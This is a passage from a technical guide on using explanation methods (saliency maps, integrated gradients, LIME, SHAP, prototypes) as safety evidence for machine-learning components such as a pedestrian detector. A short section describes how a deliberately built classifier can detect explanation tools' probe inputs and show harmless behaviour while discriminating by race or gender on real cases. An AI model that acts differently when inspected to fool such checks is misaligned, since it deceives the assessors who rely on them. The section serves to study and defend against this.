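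Even a faithful attribution shows only which attributes a system used, not how it used them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes these two kinds of explanation, placing saliency maps in the first group and decision trees in the second. A saliency map could mark a pedestrian's legs whether the detector had recognised them as legs or as two dark vertical bars. An engineer could test for this by showing the detector fence posts and checking whether it reports a pedestrian.

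### No hidden behaviour remains

This claim needs a global explanation, but global explanations are often approximations. If a decision tree that imitates the detector agrees with it on 99% of images, the hidden behaviour may lie in the other 1%. Sheh and Monteath point out that, in general, the only way to find where a post hoc explanation differs from the system is to probe the system. Relying on the explanation therefore requires the same kind of testing that it might have replaced.

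Local explanations also leave a gap, but an engineer can estimate its size. Suppose the engineer checks explanations for 1,000 images drawn at random from the ODD and finds nothing odd. Even if all the explanations are faithful, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 images in the ODD would have odd explanations. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that could still mean up to about 108 such images an hour.

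Searching for problematic inputs is more efficient than sampling. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that makes the network give a different output. Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's output was to continue ventilation. Each changed at least five features, including the ventilator's mode and the result of a breathing trial, and they took this as a sign of robustness for that patient. They acknowledged that one patient is not enough. Five is also only the fewest changes that the software found, and a different search might find fewer.

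Besides explanations, the developer needs tests across the whole ODD, monitors that detect inputs outside it and, where possible, mathematical proofs about what the network does in a given region.

### A failure has been understood and corrected

Local explanations are most directly useful after something has gone wrong, because there is a particular output to explain. Delseny and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure of a fully autonomous system. Investigators would look for the root cause, as with any system. They would also have to establish the scope of the failure, meaning the other circumstances in which it would happen, which is difficult because the learning algorithm determined that scope internally.

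Sheh and Monteath give the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which attributes of the turtle caused the mistake and how the system learned to make it from the training data, which might suggest where else it will make the same mistake. A heat map of the frame it got wrong is not enough to explain both.

Jia and colleagues used influence functions to connect an error with the training data. They had trained one version of the network without the patients whose tube doctors had to put back within 48 hours, and another version with them. They then took a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained on all the patients wrongly predicted that this one was ready. For each training example z, they estimated its effect on the loss for the test patient t:

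I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the gradients change. A positive result means giving z more weight in training would make the prediction for t worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were patients whose tube had been reinserted. Jia and colleagues decided to exclude this group.

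The evidence is modest. It concerns one patient, chosen because the versions disagreed, and overall accuracy changed only slightly. But the explanation led to a specific suspicion about the data, and developers can test such suspicions by retraining.

According to Delseny and colleagues, a person understands a system if they can infer how it will behave without running experiments. This is a good criterion, and an assessor can turn it into a test. Suppose the SMIRK team concluded that the anomaly detector rejects the construction worker because of his clothes. They should then be able to predict that the businesswoman in the same clothes will also trigger rejections, and that the man in a suit will not. If both predictions are right, the team can argue that they have understood the failure. To show that they have corrected it, they would still have to retrain, run the same test on new images,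 and check that the new version has not become worse elsewhere.

### The operator can tell when to distrust an output

The operator has less time than an investigator and usually needs less detail. Delseny and colleagues describe a system that hands control to a person when it cannot handle a situation. That person has to understand the situation, why they must take over, what problem remains unsolved and what they can do about it. They do not need to know the network's internal logic, and explaining it could cause harm by slowing them down. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis, however, does need the reasons for it.

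SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, developed software to detect when a prediction deserves distrust. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, a report on the first 18 months, lists three situations that the software should recognise:

- The input is unlike the training data, as when a system trained to identify people sees a dog.
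- The input resembles the training data, but the model is still unable to make a trustworthy prediction.
- The input contains too little information, for instance because objects overlap.

The distinction is useful because each case needs a different response. If one pedestrian partly hides another, the next camera frame may solve the problem, but a network that does badly on close-ups will probably do no better in the next frame. SMIRK's anomaly detector addresses only unfamiliar inputs.

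*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, proposes a monitoring system between the vehicle and its users. It would check each driving module's output and use information from the modules to answer users' questions. To support the claim about operators, a developer would have to measure how often such a monitor raises false alarms and misses real errors, and test whether people react correctly in the time they have.

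### What SAFEXPLAIN did with explanations

SAFEXPLAIN's partners also tried to make explanations a regular part of development. Their *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex to conventional procedures for managing functional safety, adds steps for AI to the usual life cycle of requirements, design and testing. *EXPLib*, a software library from the Swedish partner RISE, collects explanation methods and describes how engineers can use them to support activities in that life cycle, for both the data and the model. An engineer could then give an assessor explanations from each stage instead of a few pictures made at the end.

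The three test cases were a spacecraft that navigates autonomously, a car that identifies and avoids pedestrians, and a train that detects obstacles on the rails. According to AIKO, the company that led the spacecraft case, the project assessed how safety-critical each application was and provided tools for understanding how it worked.

In July 2025 the project presented a demonstrator that partners had adapted to all three cases. It combines the network with supervision and diagnostic components, and insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI influences decisions but does not determine them alone. This arrangement makes the system safer even if the explanations are poor, so a successful demonstration is better evidence for the architecture than for the explanations.

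There is little public evidence on the explanations themselves. CORDIS reports that "relevant entities" had assessed the safety life cycle positively by March 2024, but it does not name them or give figures for how often the trust checks were right. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a project partner, described a plan for certification experts inside and outside the consortium to review the results, and an assessor would learn most from those reviews.

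### Tests for an explanation

Delseny and colleagues warned in 2021 that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were "still lacking". Ward and Habli add that even explanations tuned for high fidelity can mislead, because they do not capture causes, quite different explanations can fit the same model, and small changes to the input can alter them considerably. Jia and colleagues found no agreed measures of explanation quality. A developer who wants to use an explanation as evidence therefore has to propose tests and set the pass marks before seeing the results. Four tests are a sensible minimum. In the formulas below, f(x) is the detector's pedestrian score for image x, and A(x) is the saliency map, with one number per pixel.

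A deletion test measures faithfulness. Software divides the image into blocks and covers them with grey one at a time, starting with the block that has the highest attribution. It then repeats this in random order and compares the scores:

D(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ [f(rₖ) − f(tₖ)], for k = 1 to K

Here tₖ is the image with the top k blocks covered, and rₖ is the image with k random blocks covered. If D is well above zero, the map's top blocks matter more than random ones, and if D is near zero, the map is no better than chance. The test can mislead because the network never saw grey blocks in training, so the score may fall simply because the image looks strange. It can also undervalue a good map when features are redundant. If either the head or the legs would be enough for a detection, covering the head changes little, even though the network uses both.

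For stability, the developer can use a local Lipschitz ratio, which compares the change in the map with the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The maximum is over all images x′ that are within a small distance ε of x and leave the output the same. The double bars denote the size of a difference, for instance the square root of the sum of its squared values. A high L means that a little camera noise could produce a quite different map without changing the detector's decision. Software can try only some of the possible x′, so it may miss the worst one. A method that drew the same map for every image would get a perfect L of zero, so stability is useful only if the maps are also faithful.

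To measure coverage of the ODD, the developer divides it into cells, such as each combination of distance, lighting and clothing, and calculates

C = (cells with at least n explained images) / (all cells)

The cells could come from a list like exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which covers SAFEXPLAIN's three domains. The developer should report the other test results for the worst cell as well as the average, because SMIRK's average did not show how often the component missed the construction worker.

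The last test is whether the explanation can be reproduced on the inference model. For each of N images, the engineer marks the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution in the trained network (T) and in the inference model (P), and calculates the average overlap:

R = (1/N) · Σ |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

R is 1 if the two sets of pixels always match and 0 if they never overlap. Some inference models run on hardware that cannot compute gradients, but the engineer can still repeat the deletion test on them, because the test needs only their outputs. Jia and colleagues add that developers should regenerate the explanations whenever they update the model.

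### Worked example: the pedestrian or the crossing?

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer claims that "the detector responds to the pedestrian, not to the crossing markings". The test set has 1,000 images of a person on a zebra crossing, and the detector finds the person in every one. For each image, the developer calculates the share of the attribution that lies outside the person's outline:

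s(x) = Σ |Aᵢ| over pixels outside the person / Σ |Aᵢ| over all pixels

In 37 images the share is above one half, and much of it lies on the white stripes.

These 37 maps are a reason to doubt the claim, but they do not refute it. The maps may be unfaithful, and even a good detector uses pixels just outside the person, because it can recognise a person's outline only by comparing the coat with the road behind it.

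The other 963 maps do not confirm the claim either. If 30% of the attribution lies on the stripes, that may still be enough to lift the score above the detection threshold.

To test the claim about the markings, an engineer edits the image to replace them with plain asphalt, leaves the person untouched, and runs the inference model again. Editing an image can itself disturb a network, so the engineer also makes a control image, using the same tool to repaint an equal area of plain road and leaving the markings in place.

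| Original image | Images | Pedestrian missed without markings | Pedestrian missed in control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attribution outside the person | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| Most attribution on the person | 963 | 14 | 5 |

Without the markings, the detector misses 24% of the people in the suspicious images and 1.5% of those in the rest, so the maps did identify images where a miss is more likely. But the detector finds the person in 28 of the 37 suspicious images, and 14 of the 23 misses occur in images whose maps looked fine. A developer who examined only the 37 would have overlooked most of the misses.

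The engineer then erases the person and keeps the markings. The detector reports a pedestrian in 6 of the 1,000 images. In a car like SMIRK's, such false detections could cause ghost braking.

The claim is therefore false as the developer worded it. The developer could add training images of people away from crossings, retrain the network and repeat both tests on new images. Alternatively, the developer could propose a weaker, numerical claim, such as a limit on how often removing the markings changes the decision. A detector that relies on crossing markings is most dangerous to people who cross the road where there are none, so the assessor should ask for the miss rate there, even if missing 23 people in 1,000 might look acceptable beside SMIRK's limit of 7% at close range.

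## What do saliency maps and feature attributions show, and how reliable are they?

In the crossing example, the developer used saliency maps without saying how the software calculated them. This matters because different methods can give very different maps for the same network and image. A feature attribution, such as a saliency map, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output, but methods define "contribution" in different, reasonable ways.

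### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution for a pixel i is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the pedestrian score f changes as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels.

A gradient describes only tiny changes, which causes trouble when a network is already certain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a very small network:

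f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Its gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though the input matters, since the output would have been 0 at x = 0. Similarly, if SMIRK's detector already gave a person ten metres ahead its maximum confidence score, making the person's coat slightly brighter would not change the score, and the gradients on the coat could be close to zero.

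Their solution, called integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

In the example, with b = 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

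This equals f(2) − f(0), as it must. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(b)

The software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. An assessor can easily ask for this check, but it shows only that the software approximated the integral accurately.

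They justified the method with axioms because they could find no experiment that reliably distinguished a bad map from a badly behaved network. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the example above. Another is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method satisfying certain sets of axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. These proofs don't establish that the axioms are relevant to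 an assessor's question.

The tests below include three variants of the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the result less speckled. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero wherever the network applies ReLU, the function max(0, z). The resulting maps are sharp and attractive, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

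### Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, and so gives a coarser map. That layer produces a stack of small grids A¹, A² and so on, each with the responses to one learned pattern at every position. For a class score y, such as "pedestrian", the software averages the gradient of y over the Z positions of each grid to get a weight for that pattern. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

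wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ, summed over all positions

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Finally, the method enlarges the map M to the size of the image. Suppose two patterns, roughly "legs" and "stripes", have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their responses are 2 and 1, the map has the value 0.5 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8. On a road marking where the responses are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, but the map shows 0 because it replaces negative sums with 0. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a blank area lowered the score or had no effect.

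LIME needs no access to the network's interior. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the procedure. The software makes many altered copies x′ of the input and runs the network on each. For an image, it typically hides random patches. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results, giving a larger weight π to copies that are closer to the original:

minimise Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

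The term Ω(g) penalises models with many non-zero coefficients, and the coefficients that remain are the attributions. These attributions depend on how much the copies differ from the original. If every copy in the one-input example lay between 1.5 and 2.5, the output would always be 1 and LIME would miss the feature, just as the gradient does.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Starting with all features absent, the software adds them one by one and credits each with the change in the output when it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all n! orders of the n features:

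φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Here v is the network's output when only the listed features are present, and the sum is over the orders. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian if it recognises a head or legs, and the image contains both. Removing the head changes nothing because the legs are still there, and removing the legs changes nothing either. A method that removes one feature at a time would give both a score of zero. Shapley values share the credit:

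| Order of arrival | Credit for the head | Credit for the legs |
|---|---|---|
| Head, then legs | 1 | 0 |
| Legs, then head | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both results are correct. An assessor who wants to know whether the detector would still find a person whose legs are behind a parked car can use the removal test, which shows that it would. The Shapley values show that both features can produce the detection, but a value of 1/2 for the legs does not mean that the score would halve without them.

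Even methods that satisfy similar axioms can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the attribution to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output rises only after both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

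Computing exact Shapley values for images is infeasible. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and the network would have to run 10,000 times for each of the 10,000! orders. SHAP, a widely used method and software package, estimates the values from a sample of feature combinations and, for images, hides whole groups of pixels at once. One version uses the same formula as LIME, with weights taken from game theory. SHAP must also replace absent features with something, usually values from other examples in the data.

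### The choice of baseline

Both integrated gradients and SHAP therefore depend on what the developer treats as "absent", and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a very simple detector looks for contrast by subtracting the brightness of the coat, c, from the brightness of the road behind it, r:

f = r − c

The person wears a black coat, so c = 0, and the road has brightness r = 0.6. Integrated gradients gives the attributions below for three uniform baseline images. Shapley values with the same baselines would be identical because the function is linear.

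| Baseline | Road | Coat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| White (1) | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, and all three baselines have the score of zero that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They prefer a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and may give cleaner pictures. But a black baseline gives no attribution to a black coat, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for its pixels.

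The developer in the crossing example measured the share of the attribution that fell outside the person's outline. For this contrast detector, that share would be 100% with the black baseline, 17% with the grey one and 29% with the white one. A developer free to choose the baseline after seeing the maps could make the detector look suspicious or sound. The assessor should ask the developer to specify the baseline before seeing the maps, and to report results for at least one other baseline as well.

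Choices made before training can also affect explanations. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers built with different metrics, which are ways of measuring the distance between two data points. Changing the metric can alter the explanations while leaving the classifiers' performance about the same. The paper recommends that developers report the metric as part of the model's description.

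### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

A map can look convincing simply because it shows the outlines of objects, which software can find without any trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight-randomisation test, they started with Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, from the output back to the input, until no trained weights remained. At each stage, they recalculated the maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

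"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps from before and after a network's weights were randomized, using measures of visual similarity and rank correlation. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, even for a completely random network. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. By this test, neither of these two methods would help an engineer find out what the trained network had learned.

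Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomised, because both methods multiply by pixel values and the picture itself shows through. The signs of the attributions were scrambled, however, and with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports a rank correlation close to zero for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer of an Inception network. Many heat maps show only absolute values, so an assessor could mistake the map of a partly random network for a good one.

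For the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which an observer could find plausible. Integrated gradients also kept the digit's shape.

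In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suggested that the choice of images might explain some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random network might both highlight the digit. They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label. They trained a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves of the image for an untrained one.

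Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights. The evidence is mainly example maps, but engineers can build similar tests for safety work. They could train one copy of the network to detect pedestrians and another to detect traffic cones, then check whether the two copies highlight different areas of an image that shows a pedestrian beside a cone.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight test to rank attribution methods. They compared it with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the 30 regions with the highest attribution instead of covering them with grey. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this deletion test, but worse than all three on the weight test.

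Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the weight test because two random patterns never resemble each other, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Second, a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the output depend on it. Features that produce strong responses also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove that when strong responses are at least ten times as large as an equal number of weak ones, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more through random weights.

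Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been misleading.

They accept the principle that an explanation should change when the network changes, but want the test used only as pass or fail. This seems right, and it makes a pass weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The result rules out a map that does not depend on the weights, but a noisy map would also have passed. Developers of a component like SMIRK would also have to run the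 test on their own network, because results for classifiers may not hold for detectors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both randomisation tests for detectors.

### Manipulated explanations

An assessor might expect two nearly identical images with the same output to have nearly the same explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that this need not be so. They chose an arbitrary target map T and searched for a slightly altered image x′ that would produce it:

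minimise ‖A(x′) − T‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the saliency map A(x′) towards the target, while the second keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. γ sets the balance between them. In one example, a photograph of a dog was given the saliency map of a cat. In another, the target was an image of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

Experiments on VGG-16, a standard network, altered images so that their saliency maps would match chosen targets. The experiments used 100 images for each of six methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The resulting maps closely resembled the targets, and the images looked almost unchanged. The predicted class stayed the same in every case, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

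This happens because the gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by all images with the same score. If that surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way while the score stays constant. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the map on a smoothed copy of the network, in which a rounded curve replaces the sharp corner of each ReLU. Smoothing restored the original maps and made new attacks harder, even when the attacker targeted the smoothed version. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. But the map then describes the smoothed copy, so the developer still has to test the map on the inference model.

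The experiment shows that a stable output doesn't guarantee a stable map, so an assessor has to measure the map's stability separately. It doesn't show that the maps of normal frames are arbitrary, because the images came from a deliberate search of a few thousand steps, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to have the same effect.

A dishonest developer could go further and build a network that hides its own faults. Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP run the network on artificial inputs that differ from real data. They trained a second classifier to recognise these artificial inputs and combined the parts as follows:

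e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Each discriminatory classifier had two parts. The part that handled real cases based its decisions entirely on race or gender, while the other used harmless features. In tests on data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, LIME and SHAP reportedly could produce innocuous explanations for these classifiers. Researchers have since proposed defences, for instance in *SHLIME* (2025).

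Fraud is probably not an assessor's main worry, but honest designs can also produce misleading explanations. If an engineer ran LIME on the whole of SMIRK's pedestrian-recognition component, hiding patches of the images might make them unfamiliar enough for the anomaly detector to reject them. The resulting map would then show what triggers the anomaly detector, not how the network recognises a person. The engineer should explain the recognition network and the anomaly detector separately, and record how many of the altered images the component rejects.

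### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result than those so far, which concern particular methods and networks. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a network adds up separate functions of each feature, the attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's own function.

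The theorem is about using an attribution to predict what happens when a feature changes. Consider three networks with one input, each with x = 2 and the baseline 0:

- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2.
- g(x) = x/2, which is rising at x = 2.
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that, which is falling at x = 2.

Suppose three models each take a single input, x, and output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the value being explained. Completeness requires attributions to sum to the difference between those two outputs, so x gets an attribution of 1 in all three models. But a slight increase in x could leave the first model's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's. An engineer therefore can't tell from the attribution what a slight increase would do.

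Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many features and to any two behaviours that an engineer might want to tell apart. Suppose the engineer uses only the attribution to decide whether a network reacts to a feature. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of saying "yes" when it does react, and specificity is the worst-case probability of saying "no" when it does not. The theorem states that

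specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already does that well.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the engineer is asking about. It also assumes that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the usual attributions are correct for them.

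The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that any given detector's maps are wrong. Training might produce well-behaved networks for which attributions work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test examples per network. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the network's actual response with the response inferred from the attribution.

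In almost all of the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the network.

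The image experiments treated single pixels as features and used networks that classified small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects. An assessor is more likely to ask about a whole object, such as a coat or road marking. The results are therefore strong evidence against reading meaning into individual pixels and less direct evidence against maps of larger regions, although the theorem also covers groups of features.

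An attribution near zero does not prove that a feature has no effect, although it is often read that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers drew this conclusion about the criteria for admitting patients. The ventilator network may still depend on age, gender and ethnicity, even though their average attributions were close to zero. To check whether the network ignores gender, an engineer could change each patient's recorded gender and run the network again.

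This direct approach is what the theorems leave open. Gradients reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes, and for larger changes the engineer can run the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. If a feature can change the output by at least ε somewhere within a range δ, then n random trials detect this with a probability of at least

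1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, an effect of 1% and a range of 5%, five trials give a probability of 92%. If the network can react ten times as fast (L = 10), it takes 57 trials to reach 90%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the engineer would need about 20,000 runs with L = 1. A computer can handle that many, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

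*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The main proof, which has a computer-checked version, assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. If every pedestrian in the training data casts a shadow, one training run may produce a network that relies on the person and the next a network that relies on the shadow, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would have to put the person first for one network and the shadow first for the other. An assessor who approves a single frozen network can still ask which feature it uses, but can't assume that the answer will hold after the network is retrained.

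### Which claims attributions can support

Like all local explanations, an attribution covers only one image, so attributions cannot support the claim that no hidden behaviour remains in the operational design domain. Even for that image, the model's output may depend on a feature with zero attribution.

Saliency maps are also poor evidence that an operator can tell when to distrust an output. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, networks that did no better than guessing still produced maps with a recognisable digit. A driver or doctor who relied on a sensible-looking map would have accepted those outputs. Some methods are also slow. At ten camera frames a second, integrated gradients with 300 steps would need 3,000 gradient calculations per second, whereas plain gradients would need ten.

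When checking whether a network uses the right features, attributions are useful mainly for deciding what to test. If an engineer divides an image into 100 blocks, covering each block in turn takes 100 runs and covering every pair takes another 4,950, but covering every possible combination would take about 10³⁰. The engineer can use a map to pick out a few suspicious combinations, such as all the white stripes of a crossing. The engineer then edits the image, as in the crossing example, and uses the measured result as evidence. The developer should also test some regions that the map leaves blank, to estimate how often it misses regions that affect the output.

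This combines explanation with robustness testing. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They found that researchers mostly studied explainability, robustness and verification separately.

Before relying on a map even as a guide, an assessor can reasonably ask the developer for the following:

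- A record of the method, the baseline and the treatment of negative values, fixed before anyone sees the maps.
- A pass on the weight-randomisation test for this network.
- A test on images for which the correct map is known, such as the pedestrian beside a cone.
- The four general tests for explanations: deletion, stability, coverage and reproduction on the inference model.

Attributions are best suited to supporting a developer's claim to understand a particular failure, because such a failure often has a natural baseline. For example, when SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects an image of the construction worker, the simulator can render the same scene with the worker replaced by the businessman, in the same position and light. If the detector accepts that image, the engineer can use it as the baseline for explaining the anomaly score with integrated gradients. Pixels that are the same in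 both images get an attribution of exactly zero, and the remaining attributions add up to the difference between the two scores.

If most of this difference fell on the helmet, the team would suspect that the helmet was the cause. But the map could still be misleading, because the path between the two images consists of blends of two men, which the network never saw in training. The team should therefore test the suspicion with new images. If the helmet is the cause, the anomaly detector should accept the construction worker without it and reject the businessman wearing one.

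## What do prototypes and concepts show about what a network has learned?

A saliency map might show that SMIRK's anomaly detector reacts to the pixels of a helmet, but not whether the detector has learned anything like "helmet". To find out, engineers try to describe what the network represents. Prototypes are stored pieces of training images that the network compares with a new image. Concepts are human-named properties, such as "wheel" or "wet road", that engineers link to activity inside the network. Feature visualisation produces images that make a chosen part of the network respond most strongly.

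### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They trained it to recognise 200 species of bird.

The first layers come from a standard image network. They turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describe each cell by a list z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The next layer holds ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is a list p of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² between every prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity score:

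s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a near and a far match give these scores:

| Match | d² | (d² + 1)/(d² + ε) | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 |
| Far | 4 | 1.25 | 0.22 |

The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε was 0.0001, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

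The score rises steeply when the distance is already small. Reducing d² from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.2 points, while reducing it from 4 to 3 adds only 0.06. A few very close matches can therefore decide the result.

The last layer adds up the weighted scores for each species. At first, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others have −0.5. The final stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a high total for "woodpecker" comes from resemblance to woodpeckers and not from a lack of resemblance to sparrows. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the total.

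During training, the loss penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real image. The developer then projects each prototype onto the training data by replacing it with the closest cell from any training image of the same species. An engineer can then name the image each prototype comes from.

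Projection changes the network, so it can change the outputs. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only a little, and some other conditions hold, the score of the right class falls by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

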